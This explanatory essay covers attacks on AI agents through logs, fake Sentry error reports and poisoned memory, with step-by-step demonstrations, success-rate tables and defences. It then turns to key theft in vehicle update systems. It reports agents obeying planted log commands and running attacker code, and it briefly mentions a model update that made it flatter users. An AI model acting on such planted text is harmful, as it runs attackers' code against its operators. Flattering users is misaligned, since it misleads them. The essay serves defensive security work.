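Many companies let AI agents investigate faults in their computer systems. When an alert goes off, the agent reads the logs, diagnoses the fault, and either proposes a repair or carries it out. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) published the first security analysis of these agents, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations). The attacker they consider has no password or inside knowledge, only access to the company's public website.

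The attack exploits the good programming practice of logging any input that causes a failure, so that engineers can investigate it. If a visitor to a social network tries to follow a user who doesn't exist, the server may log whatever the visitor typed as the username, which can be a whole paragraph.

Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated the attack on SocialNet, a test application whose faults were handled by an agent running on GPT-4o.

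1. Their program looked for every place where the site accepted input, then sent requests designed to fail. In one run, 120 requests left 29 log records containing the attacker's text.
2. The text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a repair, which was to install web server software from a source the attacker controlled.
3. The failed requests raised the error count enough to set off an alert, which started the agent.
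4. The agent checked several measurements, reached the poisoned logs at its fifth step, and adopted both the false cause and the repair.

The agent also looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to its diagnosis. An engineer reviewing the diagnosis would have seen an accurate technical detail next to the false conclusion. Human approval is a weaker defence if the agent makes the attacker's case more convincing.

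The same agents usually recognised ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a model to abandon its task and do something else. In this attack, the planted text instead describes an easy way for the agent to finish its task. The text also got past Microsoft and Meta filters meant to detect prompt injection.

### How often models obey the logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often eight models obeyed commands planted in cloud logs. Shah wrote 32 attacks and 10 harmless log entries, surrounded them with realistic content, and tested each model five times on every entry. An attack counted as a success only if the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly. The test system intercepted every command, so none ran.

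| Model | Success rate when the agent may fix problems | Success rate when told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Stronger models have since replaced most of these, so the table is more reliable as evidence that models differ greatly than as an estimate of how often an attack would work today. Shah's agents could also try any command, which many deployed agents can't.

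Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from doing something dangerous. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but it tried another dangerous command in 31 trials. It did so in none of its 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text influenced it. Shah draws a similar lesson from Opus 4.6, but the evidence is weaker. Opus tried dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials with poisoned logs and 18% of trials with harmless ones, so the attacks may have had little effect on how often it tried them.

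When filters scanned the logs, Google's caught none of the 32 attacks and Microsoft's caught one. Both filters caught the same attack text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. Shah therefore recommends checking the agent's commands instead. A simple policy would let the agent read whatever it needs, require a person's approval before it changes anything, and block the riskiest commands, such as those that alter access rights.

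### Fake error reports

Programmers often collect crash reports through an error tracker such as Sentry. A website that uses Sentry gives every visitor's browser a key for sending reports, so anyone can copy the key and report an error that never happened. According to TechSpective (2026), Cloudflare and Datadog also use public keys of this kind by design.

The security company Tenet showed that an attacker can take over a coding agent with a fake error report, an attack it calls agentjacking. When a developer asks the agent to fix an error, the agent fetches the fake report through Sentry's MCP server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attacker's text can't be distinguished from Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. The agent then runs the attacker's code on the developer's computer, with the developer's privileges.

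Tenet, which specialises in securing AI agents, reported that in a controlled test, agents at more than 100 organisations acted on a fake error. One of those organisations was a company worth about $250 billion. Tenet benefits if companies worry about such attacks, but 100 organisations is a lot for a single technique.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. That seems to conflict with Shah's finding that a short instruction stopped most attacks. The results may differ because Shah told the agents not to fix anything, whereas Tenet's targets had been asked to fix an error.

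*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found a related weakness in a coding assistant that handles problem reports on GitHub. The assistant compared the reported error message with the code instead of trying to reproduce the fault, so an attacker could invent an error and get the assistant to change its copy of the code to match. Reproducing the fault first would have given the assistant some evidence that the attacker hadn't written. An attacker could also put instructions in a report that the assistant would read but a person looking at the page wouldn't see.

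### Poisoned memory

Some agents store past interactions and look up similar ones when they get a new request. An attacker who can add to this memory can change the agent's later answers without retraining the model. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user does this just by asking questions.

Suppose everyone at a company shares one Larch memory, and an attacker wants Larch to answer questions about the payments database from an outdated copy. The attacker asks about the database and adds a hint that its data has moved to the copy. Larch follows the hint and stores the question with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter hints, until the stored question looks ordinary but the reasoning still leads to the outdated copy. When a colleague asks something similar, Larch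 finds the stored question and follows the same reasoning.

In the original tests, malicious records entered memory more than 95% of the time, and the full attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that these tests used idealised settings. A memory that already held many legitimate records about the payments database would probably be harder to poison, because Larch would often retrieve one of those instead of a malicious one.

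Some systems store only a summary of each conversation, and summarization may remove or reword text that an attacker planted. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack meant to survive summarization, and *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction.

Giving each user a separate memory would stop one user from misleading another this way, but it wouldn't help if the victim's own agent read a poisoned web page or log and remembered it. The operator should also record where each memory came from, so that it can delete everything from a malicious account or page. Restoring older weights would leave the poisoned memory in place.

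### What an agent's records contain

A trace is a record of what an agent did during a session. For Larch, it could include the user's prompts, the files Larch opened, the commands it ran and the results its tools returned. If Larch logged in to a database, the trace may also contain the password.

In a blog post, Foma (2026) argues that any record of what an agent saw will contain the session's secrets, citing an agent called Hermes. Hermes saved a full copy of each failed request for debugging, including the key that authorised it. Its export feature excluded obvious locations of secrets, such as password files and session transcripts, but included these copies. Foma also put a fake key in a test installation and ran a tool for investigating security incidents, which copied the key unchanged into its evidence file. This was only one test, but it shows that an investigation can spread the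 secrets it finds.

Website analytics usually contain less information than an AI system's logs. The Mixpanel breach of November 2025 exposed OpenAI customers' contact details but no conversations. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) traces the breach to a fraudulent text message. OpenAI warned customers that attackers could use the stolen details to write convincing phishing messages. The company first described the victims as users of its developer service, then clarified in December that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had filed help requests or logged in to the developer site.

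A year later, attackers broke into Mixpanel again, this time through a flaw in open-source software. According to KBY Technologies' *Mixpanel Breach* (2026), they began exploiting it on 26 November 2026, and Mixpanel found the cause on 1 December. Mixpanel has not announced how many customers were affected or what the attackers took.

### From stolen traces to a malicious extension

A more serious case began at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies and had two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first on a well-known criminal group motivated by money.

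Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a collection of coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025, that were cleared for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that an attacker got the key through Fireworks and copied the traces. The traces contained credentials from fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, but those credentials let the attacker into some of the online services Cursor's staff used. There the attacker found old source code, support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

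On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. As at Cline, the attacker had moved from a telemetry pipeline to an update pipeline.

Cursor's own program was safe because the company ships it from a separate system that the attacker never reached, and no signing keys leaked. Open VSX, the registry that supplies the marketplace's extensions, never contained the malware, so comparing the hash of each stored extension with that of the registry's copy would have revealed the swap.

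Other Fireworks customers lost different kinds of data. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, lists Uber drivers' licence details and conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Uber's alerts never went off, because the attacker used valid credentials that belonged to Fireworks.

### Collecting less and redacting early

After the breach, Cursor restricted where some of its credentials would work and expanded its scanning for stored secrets. Scanning helps, but it finds a password only after someone has stored it and perhaps shared it with a supplier. Foma recommends removing secrets from a record before writing it.

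Larch's program could remove passwords on the user's computer, before sending anything. This would also be more accurate, because the program can read the passwords in the user's settings files and remove exact matches, while a scanner at the operator's end can only look for strings that resemble passwords. Both methods can miss a password in an unusual format.

Even a very good redactor can leave credentials in the logs for a thief to find. Suppose Larch sends a million traces, 1% of them contain a credential, and the redactor removes 99% of those credentials. The remaining 100 would still be a risk, because a single credential with enough access could let an intruder in.

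The operator can avoid much of this risk by collecting less. To find out why Larch crashes, the operator may need only the type of error, the version number and the name of the function that failed. Cursor's breach didn't expose the prompts or code of customers who used its Privacy Mode. Sending little data also makes unexpected traffic easier to notice, including traffic from malware disguised as telemetry, like the stealer in agent-framework.

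David recommends sending suppliers the minimum data, limiting what each key can access and where it works, and practising how to cut a supplier off quickly.

### Separating outsiders' text from the rest of the log

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes untrusted text from telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on logs having a predictable structure and agents rarely needing to know what a user typed. If a request to follow someone failed, for example, such a defence could keep the time and type of error but replace the name with a placeholder. The agent would still see that thousands of requests had named users who don't exist. In experiments on an established benchmark, AIOpsShield blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its job.

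Hiding user text from the agent would be harder for Larch's operator, because some bugs depend on what the user typed. If Larch crashes on file names that contain a certain accent, hiding the names would also hide the cause. The operator could show the agent only each name's length and the kinds of characters in it, and let an engineer look at the original.

If each copy of Larch signed its crash reports with its own key, a stranger couldn't fake a report from someone else's computer. An attacker could still install Larch and send false reports from that copy, but the operator could trace them to one account and block it. Signatures wouldn't have helped SocialNet, because its own server wrote the poisoned logs.

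### Protecting logs from later changes

An intruder who gains control of a server may edit its logs to hide the break-in. The operator can detect this with a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before. If the intruder changes record 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 51. The intruder could update record 51 to match, but that would change record 51's hash, so every later record would need updating too.

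An intruder with enough time could recalculate the whole hash chain, so the operator needs to copy the latest hash regularly to a separate machine that the intruder can't alter. If the operator does this every five minutes, an intruder can rewrite at most the last five minutes of records without leaving a mismatch. A hash chain protects only against changes made after a record is written, so it would have preserved the false explanation in SocialNet's logs.

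### Deleting data and investigating incidents

Deleting records early protects users but can leave investigators with nothing to examine. Most of the traces stolen from Cursor were at least nine months old, so deleting traces after 90 days would have prevented their theft. But the SolarWinds updates went unnoticed for about nine months, and five months passed between the leak of LiteLLM's master key and its use. An operator that kept only 90 days of logs could have lost the evidence of how either attack began.

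Cursor also sent affected customers a list of the exact keys they needed to replace. To do this, it almost certainly needed some record of what the stolen traces contained.

The operator can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of a record for different periods. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent's records store identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the full content, because logging everything is expensive. The same design also makes deletion easier. Larch's operator could delete conversations after 30 days but keep, for two years, a short record of which account used which tools and whether the conversation contained a credential. If the hash chain covers the hash of each conversation instead of its text, deleting the text doesn't break the chain, and a customer who saved a copy of the conversation could still prove that it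 was genuine.

However, a hash can reveal a short secret. There are only 10,000 possible four-digit codes, so anyone with the hash of one can hash every code and find the match almost instantly. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, storing that number with the text, and deleting both together.

If the operator suspects an attack, it can suspend deletion for the affected accounts, though this won't recover anything it has already deleted. It should also limit who can open full conversations and log each time someone does. Old traces would be less dangerous if the passwords in them had expired, so Larch should use credentials that expire within hours wherever it can. Short-lived credentials matter most for data that companies keep for years, such as the conversations that Claude Code users send as feedback.

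## What over-the-air vehicle updates teach

Carmakers also send software to products they have already sold and collect data from them, and they had to start securing both pipelines some years before AI companies did. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist drove it on a highway. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection, rewrote the software on one of its chips, and used that chip to send commands to the rest of the car, including one that disabled the transmission. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a USB stick with corrected software. According to Lexgo, a legal website, the hack was among the concerns that led to the UN's later rules on car software.

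Over-the-air (wireless) updates reach cars much faster than USB sticks sent by post, but they also let an attacker who controls the update pipeline reach every car at once.

### Why cars needed more than a signature

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which run systems such as the brakes, steering and door locks. According to Uptane, the standard that adapts TUF to vehicles, a mainstream car can contain up to 100 million lines of code.

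Some ECUs have too little memory or processing power to check signatures easily, or no room to keep the old version while they install the new one. Others can reach the internet only through another computer in the car. A car may spend months in a garage and miss a key change, or run low on power halfway through an installation. Its owner may have replaced an original ECU with another company's product, so the carmaker can't be sure which ECUs the car has. A brake controller that crashes during an update on a highway can kill someone, whereas a coding assistant that crashes during an update is a nuisance.

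Carmakers also need to send different files to different cars, even cars of the same model, because their parts vary. Ideally, the carmaker would sign a separate list of files for each car whenever that car requests an update. But only an automated server can do this for millions of cars, so its signing key would have to stay online, where it is easier to steal. According to the standard, older methods forced carmakers to choose between security and customisation.

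### How Uptane works

Uptane avoids that choice by using two repositories with separate keys. The image repository holds the software files, called images, and signed lists of their hashes. People control it and update it fairly rarely, so its most important keys can stay offline. A carmaker can also let the company that makes the brake controller sign the brake software. The director repository is an automated server that chooses which images each car should install.

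An update goes roughly as follows.

1. Each ECU signs a report containing its serial number, the hash of the software it is running, the time, and a number that changes with every report so that nobody can replay an old one. A more capable ECU, the primary, collects the reports, adds the car's identification number, signs the result and sends it to the director.
2. The director compares the reports with an inventory, a private database of each car's ECUs and their keys. If an ECU is missing or a signature doesn't match, the director should drop the request.
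3. The director works out a compatible set of files and signs a list of which ECU should install which file.
4. The primary checks the director's list, then fetches the image repository's list and compares the two. Each file must have the same name, size and hash in both. This is called full verification.
5. The primary downloads the files, checks their hashes and passes them to the other ECUs.
6. Each ECU makes its own checks and installs its file when it is safe to do so, for instance once the car is parked. It then signs a new report.

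An ECU too weak for full verification can use partial verification, which checks only the time and the director's signed list of files. An ECU that can't do even this may not receive over-the-air updates. In its simplest form, partial verification also skips the list of trusted keys, so the ECU has no secure way to learn that the carmaker has replaced a stolen director key.

### What a thief can do with the keys

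Suppose a car's brake controller runs version 5 of its software, and the image repository offers version 6. An attacker steals the director's keys, takes over the director's connection to the car, and signs a list that assigns the brake controller a malicious file under version 6's name. The primary looks up that name in the image repository's list, finds that the hash doesn't match the one in the director's list, and stops the installation.

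The thief then tries version 4 of the brake software, a genuine file with a known flaw. Its hash matches in both lists. Uptane recommends but does not require giving each file a release counter, which lets the primary reject a file whose counter is lower than the last one. A carmaker that leaves out the counter loses this protection.

The thief can still do some harm with genuine files. If version 6 of the brake software works properly only with version 8 of the steering software, the thief can install the new brake software and leave the old steering software in place. The brake software is genuine and newer than the version it replaces, so the standard's required checks won't stop this. The thief can also hold back updates, which leaves known flaws unfixed.

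ECUs with partial verification are more exposed because they rely on the primary to compare the two lists. If the thief can also send data inside the car, perhaps through its diagnostic port or a hacked ECU, these ECUs may accept malicious software that the primary would have rejected.

| Keys the thief holds | ECU with full verification | ECU with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Director's only | Genuine files in a bad combination, or no updates | The same, or malicious software if the thief can send data inside the car |
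| Image repository's only | No malicious software unless the director lists it | No malicious software unless the director lists it |
| Both | Malicious software | Malicious software |

The second row holds only if someone checks new files before the director offers them. If the director automatically offers the newest files in the image repository, a thief with only that repository's keys could get malware into cars.

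A thief with both sets of keys can install any software on any car that accepts the carmaker's updates. If the thief doesn't have the root keys, the carmaker can still replace the stolen keys, but cars already running the thief's software may ignore the replacements. Uptane's threat model covers an attacker who compromises either repository but not one who compromises both. That limit is reasonable only if the two sets of keys are separate in practice.

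The standard also does not cover malware inside an approved file or attacks on the build system. An update altered during the build, as SolarWinds's was, would pass full verification because both repositories would list its hash.

### Updates that failed without an attacker

The electric truck maker Rivian sent out a faulty update on 13 November 2023. It noticed within two hours that the infotainment system was affected and cancelled the update, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Drivers of these vehicles could lose the controls for the windscreen defroster. Rivian released a corrected version two days later, and every affected vehicle had it by 19 November. The company knew of no crashes.

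The recall report gives no cause, but Rivian's head of software engineering, Wassim Bensaid, explained on Reddit that somebody had sent out "the wrong build with the wrong security certificates". In the same post, reproduced in Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*, he said that the right build had gone through beta testing. Rivian had therefore shipped a different file from the one it tested. A release system could prevent this by requiring a signed test result that contains the file's hash. The same check would catch the mistake if Larch's operator made it with a prompt or a set of weights.

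Rivian at first expected that some vehicles would need a physical repair. 404 Media later corrected its headline because they didn't.

In a more dangerous failure, some plug-in hybrid Jeep Wranglers suddenly lost power while being driven after Jeep sent out an update on Friday 10 October 2025. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes it as an update to the infotainment system. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the new software could disrupt communication between the module that handles the car's wireless connection and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then reset, cutting the power without warning.

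The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. By 14 October the regulator had received more than 200 complaints, though the manufacturer knew of no accidents or injuries. The manufacturer stopped the power losses by changing a policy on its own servers, and was still working on a final fix when it filed the report.

A staged release would have been of limited help to Jeep if the company had relied on complaints to spot trouble. The 24,238 vehicles produced 200 complaints in those four days, so a first group of 1% of them, about 240 vehicles, would have produced about two. Automatic reports of every processor reset would probably have given a much clearer warning.

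Uptane wouldn't have stopped either update, because both came from the manufacturer. A backup copy alone wouldn't have been enough either, because an ECU usually restores its backup when an installation fails, and these installations succeeded before the problems appeared. The car would have needed to run further tests before accepting the new version, and those tests could still have missed a fault that appears only on the road.

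### Volkswagen's location data

Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, collected data from the group's electric cars, including Audis, Seats and Škodas. Volkswagen said it used charging data to improve batteries and their software. According to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*, a whistleblower found in 2024 that outsiders could access the data, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told Cariad on 26 November.

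Flüpke and Kreil reported in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is") that the data included about 893 million positions from 807,357 vehicles, or about 1,100 per vehicle. For 468,721 of the vehicles, the coordinates had six decimal places, a resolution of about 11 centimetres in latitude. For the other 338,636, they had one decimal place, a resolution of about 11 kilometres.

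A separate set of records contained the names and email addresses of more than 600,000 users, so an intruder could link many of the journeys to named people. The precise positions revealed where drivers lived and worked, where they took their children to school, which of them visited a brothel, and which appeared to work for German intelligence agencies.

Flüpke and Kreil attribute the exposure to three oversights. Volkswagen left open a diagnostic page that supplied a copy of a program's memory containing working credentials. It also forgot to shorten the precise coordinates and, when fixing the leak, forgot to disable one of the compromised passwords. Cline made much the same mistake when it deleted the wrong publishing token. Volkswagen described the access as a very complex, multi-stage process, but heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports that criminals or even "bored teenagers"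 could have managed it without great difficulty.

The shortened coordinates show how much collecting less data can limit the harm from a leak. The leak exposed both groups of drivers, but it revealed where one group had parked and only the general area of the other. Someone studying batteries may need to know the local climate, and a position to within 11 kilometres is precise enough for that.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

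The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) manages vehicle regulations that many countries apply, though the United States doesn't. Under these regulations, an authority assesses each vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it, a process called type approval.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a vehicle manufacturer to show that it has processes for finding and treating cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers. If the approval authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It must also test a vehicle to confirm that the promised protections exist.

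The manufacturer's duties continue until no vehicle of that type is still in use. The manufacturer must monitor vehicles continually for attacks, using their data and logs, and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation therefore requires a telemetry pipeline, though monitoring must respect drivers' privacy. Its list of threats includes data breaches and staff who abuse their access to the manufacturer's servers.

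UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires vehicle manufacturers to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it changes anything the authority approved, and confirmation that it passed its tests. Before an over-the-air update, the manufacturer must tell the user what will change, how long the installation will take and which functions won't work in the meantime. If installing the update while the car is moving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the car until the installation finishes.

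The car must also be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. Intecs Solutions (2021), an engineering company, notes that the car also needs enough power for the update. These requirements address a flat battery or a lost connection, but not an update like Jeep's, which installed normally and failed later. The duty to test updates is more relevant to that kind of failure, although tests can miss faults.

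Inspectors need to know whether a car still runs approved software, so the regulation uses a version identifier called an RXSWIN. In an example from UL, a safety-testing company, the identifier for steering software would start with "RX79", because steering falls under UN Regulation 79, followed by the manufacturer's number for that version. If the car doesn't store these identifiers, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority and make them readable through a standard port. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) lists a proposal to revise the rules on identifiers and reports that 42 of the 43 parties present voted to adopt it, with none against.

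### What transfers to AI systems

Larch's operator could copy Uptane's two-repository design almost directly. Its release team would sign each bundle of weights, prompts and tool definitions with offline keys. An online server would sign a list of which approved bundle each customer should get. The operator needs this server anyway for A/B tests and customers with special settings. Someone who stole the server's keys could move customers between approved bundles but couldn't give them a malicious prompt.

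Like TUF's offline keys, this arrangement suits monthly releases better than Cursor's five-hour cycle. It is also awkward if the operator writes a different prompt for every customer. The release team could approve a template and limit what the server may fill in, but a free-text field would let a thief do much of what the offline keys were meant to prevent.

AI companies publish little about who holds their signing keys, so outsiders can't tell how many separate approval from selection. Cursor ships its own program from a different system than its extension marketplace. This protected the program when the attacker behind the stolen Fireworks traces put malicious extensions on the marketplace's server. The separation is useful, but it doesn't require two independent approvals for a single product.

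Per-device inventories also transfer well to AI systems. Each server and installed copy of Larch could sign a report containing hashes of what it is running, so the operator could quickly find a server still using an old prompt or the customers who received a malicious package. Uptane recommends a separate key for each ECU, which prevents a hacked unit from signing reports for another. A hacked unit can still send a false report about itself, so an operator worried about this also needs hardware attestation. Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, with a tamper-evident list of machines in Google's data centres and a public log of approved software.

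An inventory of customers' computers is itself telemetry. It should contain version numbers and hashes, and no more about the customer than the operator needs to deliver updates.

Compatible bundles matter at least as much for AI as for cars. A supplier can state that one version of the brake software needs a certain version of the steering software, and the director can apply that rule automatically. Nobody can write an equally reliable rule for a prompt and a set of weights, because a bad combination may only make some answers worse. The operator has to test the whole bundle, as OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users showed. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery, but these are narrower than a rule that every part must ship as one tested bundle.

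Recovery copies are easier to keep in a data centre than in a small ECU, though keeping a large model loaded on spare GPUs costs money. OpenAI evidently still had GPT-4o's earlier weights when it needed them in April 2025.

Just as a car should not be updated while it is moving, an agent should normally finish a task with the bundle it started with. If the operator changes Larch's tools when Larch is halfway through reorganising a customer's database, the new tools might misread the half-finished work. The operator should interrupt the task only for an urgent security fix.

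### Why type approval transfers poorly

Type approval relies on engineers being able to identify what an update affects. For new steering software, they can list the functions that changed and retest them. New weights can change any answer the model gives, so the list would have to include every function. Even a prompt edit can affect answers on other subjects. xAI, for example, blamed an instruction about South Africa for Grok's answers about the Holocaust. If every new set of weights needed approval, a model whose weights changed every five hours would need about 1,750 approvals a year.

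Tests of Larch would also prove less than tests of a steering controller. A steering controller receives a limited set of inputs, such as speed and wheel angle, and engineers can specify the right response across most of their range. Larch accepts any text, so an authority could run thousands of tests and still miss a backdoor because none of them included its trigger.

The difference is partly one of degree. Cars now use learned models too, for instance to recognise pedestrians, and Jeep's update shows that even conventional car software can interact in ways its engineers didn't anticipate. But a carmaker can at least specify that the engine should keep running when the infotainment system changes, while Larch's operator can't completely specify what good programming advice is.

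The UN regulations also assess the manufacturer's processes, and that part is much easier to apply to AI. An authority could check every three years that Larch's operator protects its keys, tests complete bundles and can roll back quickly, without approving each release. The records that Regulation 156 requires would suit prompt edits well. Engineers would be less likely to make a careless edit if they had to write down its purpose, what it might affect and which tests it had passed.

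Vehicle standards offer little help with feedback poisoning, because carmakers don't normally retrain brake software on drivers' ratings.
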